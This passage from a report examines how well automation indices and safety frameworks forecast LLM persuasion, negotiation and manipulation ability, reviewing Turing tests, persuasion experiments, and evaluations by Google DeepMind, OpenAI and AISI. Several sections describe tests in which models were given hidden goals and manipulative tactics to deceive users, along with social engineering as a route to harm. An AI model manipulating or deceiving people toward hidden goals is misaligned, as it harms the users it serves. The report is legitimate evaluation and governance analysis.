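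LLMs learn from this kind of record by predicting the next word. Suppose a customer tells a salesperson, "I'd have to ask my wife." This could be a polite refusal, a request for a better price or the truth. A programmer would struggle to write rules for telling these apart, but a model trained to predict how thousands of similar conversations continue can learn much of the difference, because people's replies reflect common sense they never state.

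Frey and Osborne came close to describing this in their section on creativity. They wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a database as rich in knowledge as a human being and a way to measure the joke's subtlety. Ten years later, they returned to the example in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* and wrote, "We now have both."

They also expected computers to do well where success is quantifiable and easy to evaluate, and persuasion met this condition too. Creative work often doesn't, because people disagree about what is valuable. But it is easy to record whether a customer bought something or whether someone's answer to a survey question changed. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model trained on this kind of record to make LLMs more persuasive.

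In Frey and Osborne's defence, nobody in 2013 had shown that predicting text could produce a fluent conversation. But they did not explain why social tasks should be an exception to the general rule that a task can be automated given enough data. The main evidence for the exception was that chatbots kept failing.

### From the Loebner Prize to controlled Turing tests

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they were when a man and a woman played the game. Many people think a machine passes if judges identify it correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about the year 2000.

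Frey and Osborne relied on the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which each judge chatted with a program and a person at the same time. The programs had not convinced the judges that they were human. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, did convince 33 percent of its judges, but it did so by pretending to be a boy from Odessa who spoke poor English.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, have since run larger and better controlled tests. Some of these included ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned whatever the user typed into a question. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge had a single partner. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges compared an LLM directly with a person. Segersven and Henttonen ran a similar test in Finnish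 in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected the LLM to fail because it had seen much less Finnish than English.

| Test | Format | LLM's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2023 | One partner | GPT-4 with its best prompt judged human in 49.7% of games | People 66%, ELIZA 22%, GPT-3.5 20% |
| English, 2024 | One partner, five minutes | GPT-4 judged human 54% of the time | People 67%, ELIZA 22% |
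| English, 2026 | LLM and person together | Three LLMs each judged to be the human at least 50% of the time | 50% means judges cannot tell |
| Finnish, 2026 | LLM and person together, no time limit | Judges wrong about ChatGPT 5.2 in 16 games, right in 17, undecided in 3 | Equal numbers right and wrong mean judges cannot tell |

Tests with a single conversation partner need a different baseline from tests that put a program and a person side by side. With a single partner, judges took real people for human only about two-thirds of the time, so GPT-4's 54 percent in 2024 was still well below human performance. The 2026 tests are more convincing, and they also use the Loebner Prize's side-by-side format. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the LLMs passed in conversations of 5 or 15 minutes.

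They passed only with suitable instructions. As Segersven and Henttonen note, the earlier successes depended on elaborate prompts that researchers had written, so some of the credit may belong to the researchers. In the Finnish test, the model wrote its own instructions. It did have one advantage, because the researchers told it how long the human's reply was so that it could match the length. They measured the judges' performance as

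identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided),

which is (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. A ratio of 0 means that the judges did no better than chance. With only 36 games, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

People can still detect LLMs in some settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 LLMs, all of whom acted as judges. The participants sometimes mistook LLMs for people but could recognise some human traits. In an earlier test with rock climbers, an LLM used the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

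These results overturn the evidence that Frey and Osborne cited, but the Turing test was never a good measure of persuasion. The prompt for the Finnish test told the model not to try to seem intelligent or helpful, and to forget details, sometimes answer evasively and avoid analytical arguments. That is nearly the opposite of what makes LLMs persuasive, since the persuasion experiments found that conversations packed with factual claims changed more minds. A machine that fails the Turing test because its answers are too knowledgeable to pass as human might still be very persuasive.

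The scores could also mislead in practice. In the 2023 test, judges mistook ELIZA for a human slightly more often than they did GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Anyone who used the test to track social ability would have concluded that machines had made no progress since ELIZA appeared in 1966.

### Persuading without a model of the listener

We might expect a machine to need some understanding of what a listener believes and wants, as well as the ability to hold a conversation, before it can persuade them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. *Planning* theory of mind is their term for using an understanding of what someone thinks and feels to plan how to change that person's beliefs or choices.

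They designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of LLMs, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the listener knows only five. The game has a trap:

- At first, the listener prefers proposal C.
- If the listener learns two particular facts, it will prefer A, which is what the persuader wants.
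- If the listener learns everything, it will prefer B.

A persuader who reveals everything therefore loses. For example, if the listener likes fast development and safety, saying that A speeds up development and C reduces safety will win them over to A. Adding that B increases both development speed and public trust could make them choose B instead.

Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. The chance of winning by revealing *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, is

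P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the second is the chance of mentioning both necessary ones. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5 percent.

The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask in the other half. The researchers compared how well members of the public and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, persuaded three kinds of listener. One was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values. The others were people acting on values assigned by the researchers, and people acting on their own values.

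| Listener | Listener's knowledge and values | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 failed almost completely when it had to find out what the bot wanted. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). It asked human listeners with assigned values only 0.4 questions per game but still persuaded about half of them.

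The researchers then worked out what the bot would have done given the same information. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's conversations would have persuaded the bot only 2 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the human participants. So o3 did not win by carefully choosing the right facts. People often volunteered what they wanted. They could also go along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good, whereas the bot stuck with its first choice. o3 also sometimes tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems.

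In the games with assigned values, the listeners almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, and in 19 percent of games they made a better one, which suggests that they were not simply gullible.

When talking to other people, human persuaders also did little of the planning the game was designed to detect. In the hidden games with assigned values, they persuaded 34 percent of the people, but their conversations would have persuaded the bot only 2 percent of the time too. People can plan around another person's beliefs when they have to, as they showed against the bot, but ordinary persuasion may seldom require it. If so, the 2013 argument was wrong about how people persuade as well as how machines would.

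The results with human listeners are less certain than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded many games because the listener's first choice did not match the listener's values, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games. When the listener's views were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant with either group of people. o3's failure against the bot may also have other causes, such as poor multi-step planning or a bad fit with such an uncooperative partner. The study shows that o3 could persuade people without displaying this skill, but it does not show that LLMs lack the skill. It also tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken.

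The agents that haggled over a car had the opposite problem, since they usually worked out what the other side wanted but did not get better deals as a result. Understanding the other person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a good result.

Frey and Osborne themselves give an example of automation reaching the same result by another route. Electric street lights that people could switch on from a substation replaced lamplighters, so nobody needed to build a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Even an accurate rating of the climbing skill lamplighters needed would have been useless for predicting when their work would be automated.

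### Different errors behind the same low rating

One error was to treat what is hard for people as hard for machines. The Finnish Turing test is an unusually clear example. When people try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to, small slips in language usually give them away. The judges looked for the same clue in a machine. In 23 exchanges, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. The model easily produced slang that human outsiders find hard to learn.

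O\*NET's level ratings can mislead in the same way. Its persuasion scale runs from asking for donations to swaying a jury, which makes the best human persuaders seem far ahead of ordinary people. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, LLMs outperformed elite debaters by more than the debaters outperformed random members of the public. A quickly improving machine may pass both groups within a short time, so a forecast that it will handle simple selling long before expert persuasion could be wrong about the delay even if it is right about the order.

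A single rating also covered persuasion in very different settings, and the setting turned out to matter a great deal for LLMs. An LLM can send a stranger a well-argued message, but it cannot take a client to dinner. The 2013 model did distinguish telemarketers from chief executives, but its ratings measured how much persuasion a job required, not whether the persuading happened in text, by telephone or in person.

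Another error was to keep using outdated judgements. The OECD's later estimates still relied on labels that described the equipment of 2013. Frey and Osborne knew that technology is hard to predict, and recalled that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had said in 1970 that a machine would match average human intelligence within three to eight years. Asking experts again would update the labels, but only if the experts did not repeat the mistake of judging machines by what humans find difficult.

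Some indices included no assessment of social ability. Once Eloundou and colleagues' rule about human interaction had excluded a task, neither improvements in LLMs nor better experts could change its label.

### What Frey and Osborne conceded in 2023

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their argument a few months after GPT-4 appeared. They accepted that LLMs could do many things that had required human social intelligence, and that any task people can do remotely might now be open to automation. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear.

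But in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) still thought that some work that relies on social skills was safe, and their reasons were better than in 2013. LLMs have no bodies, so they cannot replace a meeting in person. Trust often grows out of personal relationships, which may help explain why some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines. When venture capitalists had to work remotely during the pandemic, they relied more on people they already knew. Amazon used AI to negotiate small contracts but kept human account managers for brands such as Nestlé. Frey and Osborne added that if everyone can use AI to write love letters, how people behave on the date will matter more.

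In 2013, Frey and Osborne argued that machines would lack the intelligence for work that depends on social skills. By 2023, they were arguing mainly that machines lack a physical presence, that firms won't trust them with important customers, and that people value dealing with other people. These reasons could all remain true however persuasive LLMs become, so they defend certain jobs much better than they defend the original claim about what machines can do.

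Frey and Osborne also predicted that LLMs might already be close to the limit of their capabilities, because developers had used much of the available text, training was expensive, and computer chips might soon improve more slowly. They expected LLMs to compete with average people rather than the most talented, because LLMs learn from ordinary writing.

| Claim in 2023 | How it has fared | Evidence |
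|---|---|---|
| AI can take over many social tasks that people do remotely | Held, as a claim about ability | LLMs out-persuaded professionals in text, and GPT-5 beat trained students at haggling |
| LLMs may be near their upper limit | Failed | Later models became more persuasive and much better at bargaining |
| LLMs compete with average talent, not the best | Failed for persuasion in text, mixed for negotiation | LLMs beat champion debaters, but GPT-5 only matched students on job offers |
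| Firms will mainly use AI for routine, transactional dealings | Fits early use | Walmart's chatbot negotiated with small suppliers, and customer service ranks high in Claude's usage records |
| Meeting in person will protect social work | Untested in the main persuasion experiments | Most compared people and LLMs in text |
| Long relationships will protect social work | Untested in the main persuasion experiments | Most used a single conversation between strangers |

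Frey and Osborne were partly right about why progress might slow. They doubted that larger models alone would be enough, and among companies' own models, size did turn out to matter little for persuasion. But they also suggested that training from human feedback might have reached its limit, and post-training later made models considerably more persuasive.

They also made their forecast conditional on there being no "major breakthroughs", but did not say what would count as one, so the forecast is hard to score. If every important improvement since 2023 was a breakthrough, the forecast cannot have been wrong, but it also gave readers very little warning.

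The claims about personal contact need a proper test. Video has only a small advantage over text in political messages, but that is weak evidence about a doctor whom a patient has known for ten years. Such relationships may also not be unique to people, since an LLM that remembers earlier conversations might eventually benefit from a long relationship too.

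## Whether an exposure index can warn of dangerous capabilities

Unlike labour economists, safety teams and regulators need a forecast to warn them that an AI system could soon cause serious harm, early enough for them to prevent it. A useful warning requires a defined harm, a threshold (the level of ability at which a system could cause that harm), and a measurement that changes before a system reaches the threshold. Testers also have to draw out the best performance a determined attacker could get, which researchers call elicitation, and estimate how cheaply and widely an attacker could use that capability. Exposure indices, which economists built for another purpose, meet none of these requirements.

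### What an index leaves out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and releasing powerful models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. O\*NET has no comparable category because it describes lawful occupations. It lists neither fraud nor covert propaganda, so people rating its tasks don't have to consider how an LLM would change that work. The closest occupation to propagandist is probably public relations specialist.

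Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 index sets its threshold at halving the time a task takes a worker of average expertise. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The two measures can easily give different results. An LLM's explanation of a technique might save no time for a microbiologist who already knows it, yet give a beginner the one piece of advice he was missing.

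An exposure index can also raise a false alarm, because it gives high scores to tasks on which AI saves time. When specialists tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, they found that it could save an attacker time but rarely gave enough detail to make an attack more likely to succeed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats this finding as a reason not to raise the alarm.

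Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the level of ability it considers critical, so that it gets a signal early enough. In its cybersecurity tests, Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack, so the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. An exposure index has no sequence of increasingly dangerous tests. Eloundou and colleagues' E2 label covers software that nobody has built yet, but doesn't indicate when anyone will build it or what it will do first.

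To elicit a model's capabilities, OpenAI's testers use its most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses. They still treat the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. The 2023 rubric, by contrast, is based on an ordinary worker using an ordinary chatbot. That chatbot may refuse to write a fraudulent email, but a criminal can download a model and remove its safeguards.

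Scale matters particularly for persuasion, since

people harmed = people reached × chance of success.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skilled fraudster contacts 1,000 people in a year and deceives 1 in 50, or 20 people. An LLM that deceives only 1 in 2,000 is a much worse persuader, but if it contacts 5 million people, it will deceive 2,500. An exposure label captures little of this difference in scale, because a task counts as exposed whether an LLM cuts the time it takes by 50 percent or by 99.9 percent.

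### Six occupations close to tracked capabilities

The informal back-test below, original to this report, compares an old forecast with what happened later. It covers six occupations whose work is close to capabilities that AI developers now test for, and uses the probability of computerisation that Frey and Osborne gave each occupation in 2013. They did not offer the scores as safety warnings, and they did not pair the occupations with these capabilities.

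| Occupation | Probability of computerisation, 2013 | Related capability |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiologists | 0.012 | Helping to make biological weapons |
| Computer and information research scientists | 0.015 | Speeding up AI research |
| Application software developers | 0.042 | Writing tools for cyberattacks, speeding up AI research |
| Chemists | 0.10 | Helping to make chemical weapons |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | Manipulating public opinion |
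| Information security analysts | 0.21 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |

All six scores are below 0.3, Frey and Osborne's cut-off for low risk. Anyone who used the ranking to decide which abilities to watch would have started with those of telemarketers and cashiers and reached those of microbiologists near the end.

Direct tests have since given warnings in two of these areas. In 2025 Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis indicated that it had not. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many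 well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's warning may have come late, since Astra might already have crossed the threshold.

The back-test uses occupations chosen with hindsight, and a different choice could change the result. Telemarketers, who scored 0.99, are arguably a better match for telephone fraud than public relations specialists, and their score would have looked like a timely warning. The six results also don't amount to six separate mistakes, because all six occupations are professional jobs and most require originality, the rating that best separated Frey and Osborne's low-risk occupations from the high-risk ones.

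Frey and Osborne could also reply that automating a whole job is much harder than helping with one harmful act. If a job has *n* tasks and a machine has a probability *q* of being able to do each, independently of the others, then

chance of full automation = qⁿ.

If a job has 20 tasks and a machine has an independent 90 percent chance of being able to do each, the chance that it can do all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The job would look fairly safe even though the machine could probably do any task you picked. A would-be poisoner needs help only with whichever step he can't manage himself, not a machine that can run a laboratory, write grant applications and supervise students. The low score for microbiologists could therefore be correct about the job and still be useless as a warning of dangerous capabilities.

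Indices that score tasks separately avoid this problem, but averaging the scores creates another. If an LLM transforms one of 20 equally important tasks and doesn't affect the rest, the occupation scores 0.05. A reader of the published ranking won't see the dangerous task, even though it is in the data.

Indices are more useful once a test has found a capability, because they can show which workers it will affect. If LLMs learn to imitate a manager's emails convincingly, O\*NET can help identify the clerks who act on emailed payment instructions, and their employers can train them first. Its thousands of tasks could also serve as a checklist for finding abilities that nobody has tested. Felten and colleagues' index even gave a rough sense of direction in advance. Its original version must already have ranked many jobs that consist of talking and writing near the top, because its scores were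 very similar to those of the later version. But the index gave no date and could not distinguish a mediocre persuader from a dangerous one.

### How developers and institutes test persuasion

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have all measured persuasion more directly. Their tests differ so much that the results can't be put on a single scale:

| Tester | Task | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
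|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to early 2025 | Reply to posts from the Reddit forum r/changemyview | Replies by forum members | Leading models at about the 80th to 90th percentile | Raters judged the replies, and nobody measured changes of mind |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Write a short argument, with readers' opinions measured before and after | Arguments by ordinary people | Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as people | Single messages from a model that is now very old |
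| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Discuss a policy issue with someone who can then sign a petition or donate | Flashcards | Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures | No human persuader |
| AISI, 2025 | Argue for political positions in conversation | Control group | Average effect of 9.4 points out of 100, and 15.9 under the best conditions | Measured opinions, not actions |

AISI's entry comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. These were the most serious attempt to find out how persuasive a model could become, because the team also trained models specifically to persuade. The team's later experiments compared models with canvassers and champion debaters, a demanding human baseline that the other tests lack.

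Google DeepMind's test is the only one of the four still tied to a published safety threshold, because OpenAI has dropped the persuasion levels that its own test helped to assess. For Gemini 3 Pro, 610 people in the UK either talked with a chatbot or read flashcards arguing for one side of an issue. The chatbot had instructions to win them over and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The researchers then compared the two groups with an odds ratio:

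odds ratio = [p_chat / (1 − p_chat)] / [p_cards / (1 − p_cards)],

where p is the share of each group that changed its view or took the action. If 40 percent of the people who chatted signed a petition and 25 percent of those who read the cards did, the ratio would be (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.25 / 0.75), or 2.

Google DeepMind found no significant difference in manipulative ability between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the newer model was not close to the alert threshold. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that this ability had stopped improving, because only 421 people talked with a chatbot. Even if each model had been tested with that many people, the test would have reliably detected only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in a behavior that half of them showed. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion about the threshold,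 because the safety report doesn't say what result would have triggered the alert.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe a much larger version, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented dietary supplements. They could then back their decision with part of their bonus, for instance by investing it.

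A third of the participants read cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Half of these people talked with a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and half with a version instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up. In the policy conversations, the first version used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies and the second in 8.8 percent. The two versions still often had similar effects on what people believed and did.

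People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because the person was already resisting. Still, although another LLM can cheaply count a model's manipulative remarks, a developer can't estimate how dangerous the model is from that count alone.

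Results on one subject were also poor predictors of results on another. Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Indian participants also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that seems safe when tested on British people's political opinions may therefore still be good at persuading people in India to make bad investments.

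The health result may reflect the design of the test more than the level of danger. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to its script, and participants did find it more repetitive there. An attacker would try to remove those safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like focus-group reviews, and this made the chatbot look weaker by comparison. The researchers also changed only the model's instructions, although further training can make a model more persuasive too. A capable attacker could therefore probably achieve much more than these results show.

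Ethics limits what such tests can do. Researchers can't defraud people of their savings to see whether a model can, so they use small bonuses and invented products and tell participants the truth afterwards. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google DeepMind's laboratory study does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The company is working on ways to test deeply held beliefs ethically, and plans to add audio, video and agents that can act for themselves.

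Small deceptions can still be informative. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gave a chatbot a hidden goal, such as getting access to a user's files or selling a high-fee fund, and users made the decision that served that goal 65.4 percent of the time.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

OpenAI's first safety framework, a trial version from 2023, made persuasion one of four categories of risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, each graded from low to critical. By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month OpenAI removed the category and stopped testing specifically for persuasion. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying,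 and investigations of misuse.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model would reach this level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

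Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the manipulation level. It was published in April 2026 and was still the newest version on the company's website in late July. For a model at this level, the company recommends the same protection against theft as for one that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against anything more expensive because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It recommends stricter security for models that could speed up or automate AI research. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes some of the changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability. That objection is particularly serious for manipulation because the alert threshold is not public.

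European rules then led OpenAI to take up the subject again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second framework to meet the code and a Californian law, while keeping its existing framework for what it regards as the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

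OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the standard for severe harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower one, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It also covers influence operations and election interference, but it has three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage, and it thinks monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

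That preference makes sense because an influence operation can consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and the only sign the developer notices may be that one group of accounts is producing all of them. But monitoring begins after people have access to the model, so it can't provide an early warning. OpenAI also can't monitor a model that somebody else has built or that runs on a criminal's own computer.

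Other developers still test their models for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cybersecurity as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Does persuasion belong among severe risks?

OpenAI's case for removing persuasion rests mainly on its definition of severe harm. The company tracks a capability only if it can measure that capability and identify a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argued that many of the problems of persuasion need society-wide action, such as laws and technical standards for showing where media came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion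 as a social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

The evidence so far gives OpenAI some support. Losses from AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 were about $893 million, less than half a percent of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Propaganda and confidence tricks also existed long before AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes had faded after one month, whereas a released pathogen might keep spreading.

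The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He thought OpenAI was considering only ordinary, reversible kinds of persuasion and ignoring what much more capable systems might do. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 and got the reply that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing", with a recommendation to restore the category. An LLM's verdict on its developer's policy is weak evidence, but the point about more capable systems is serious, because a framework for future risks should not depend entirely on the damage done so far.

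Temporary changes in attitude can also have lasting consequences, because an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. OpenAI's definition is based on deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a rigged election that caused none of these would not qualify, however much it damaged a country in other ways.

Average effects on the public are also a poor guide to the most dangerous cases, in which a system needs to convince only one person, such as an engineer with a password or an official who controls a laboratory. OpenAI recognises this elsewhere in the same framework. It is researching "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and OpenAI's definition includes successfully tricking people into giving access or information (social engineering). OpenAI therefore still treats persuasion as a component of other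 severe risks, but sets no separate threshold for it.

Much of the disagreement is over whether many small harms should count as one large one. If a million people each lose $1,000, the total loss is $1 billion, but no single incident comes near either of OpenAI's limits. Akbulut and colleagues argue that slight harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to a society, and they designed their experiments to detect it.

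On current evidence, OpenAI is probably right that persuasion alone does not meet its definition of severe harm. That does not justify dropping the tests, because the purpose of tracking an ability is to notice when it is approaching the threshold. OpenAI could have moved persuasion into the "research categories" in its 2025 framework, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks. These categories cover abilities that do not meet all the criteria but might contribute to severe harm, and the company commits to developing better ways to measure them.

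## Better ways to forecast persuasion and negotiation ability

A developer that wants to know when persuasive ability is approaching a threshold needs forecasts that somebody can check afterwards. Forecasters have tried expert surveys, tournaments, trend lines and capability scales, but very few have covered persuasion, and even fewer have covered negotiation. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work therefore comes from forecasts of other abilities, such as coding.

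### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who gave a 5 percent chance to an event that then happened scores (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90. Someone who gave it 40 percent scores 0.36, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

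Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is luck, which nothing the forecaster says can change. The second part disappears only when p equals q.

A single score means little because it depends partly on luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 5 percent chance still scores 0.90 the one time in 20 that it happens. Averages over many questions are more informative. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, in October 2025 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) averaged 0.081 on one set of questions and GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101.

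Frey and Osborne's probabilities can't be scored, because they apply over "some unspecified number of years" and the result would depend on which year the scorer picked. Their 0.99 for telemarketers would score 0.98, close to the worst possible, in a year when machines could not yet do the whole job, and 0.0001 in a later year when they could.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers at least give dates for when AI might be able to do a task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compares them with similar surveys from 2022 and 2016. Respondents estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities per task.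 The paper fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

None of the 39 tasks was to persuade someone or negotiate a deal. The closest task was providing banking services by telephone, and the closest occupation, in a separate set of questions, was retail salesperson. For occupations, respondents estimated when unaided machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people, ignoring any advantage of simply being human.

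Researchers forecast a later date for the automation of retail salespeople in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, even though language models had learned to hold a conversation in the meantime. Respondents may have been thinking of the physical parts of the job, such as fetching stock, and they were not the same people each time. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 also had later dates in the newer surveys.

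The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. For the question about every task, the first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. That gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

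In a survey about persuasion, the same experts could give dates decades apart for "When will machines replace salespeople?" and "When will a machine make more sales than a person in the same conversation?" Grace and colleagues also caution that AI researchers, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

### Forecasts that have reached their date

One survey did include a dated question about persuasion. At around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an online survey run by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the results a year later. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Among other things, they gave the chance that OpenAI would raise each of the four risk levels in its 2023 safety framework during the year. The Brier scores in the last column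 follow from their median forecasts:

| Risk area | Change in level | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Cancelled | None |

The three scores average 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, especially since all three had the same result. The weapons question accounts for most of the error. Many respondents doubted that LLMs could soon give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI notes that another study found that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

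The persuasion question was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category, the median forecast would have scored 0.36 if the company had raised the level and 0.16 if it had left the level unchanged. The question had a date and a published scale, but OpenAI controlled the scale, so respondents had to predict what the company would decide and announce as well as what its models could do.

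The same respondents did much better on tests with regularly published scores. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the level of human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. They were less accurate on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, predicting 62 percent when the best model reached 82 percent. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous, and companies could just as easily do this with persuasion scores.

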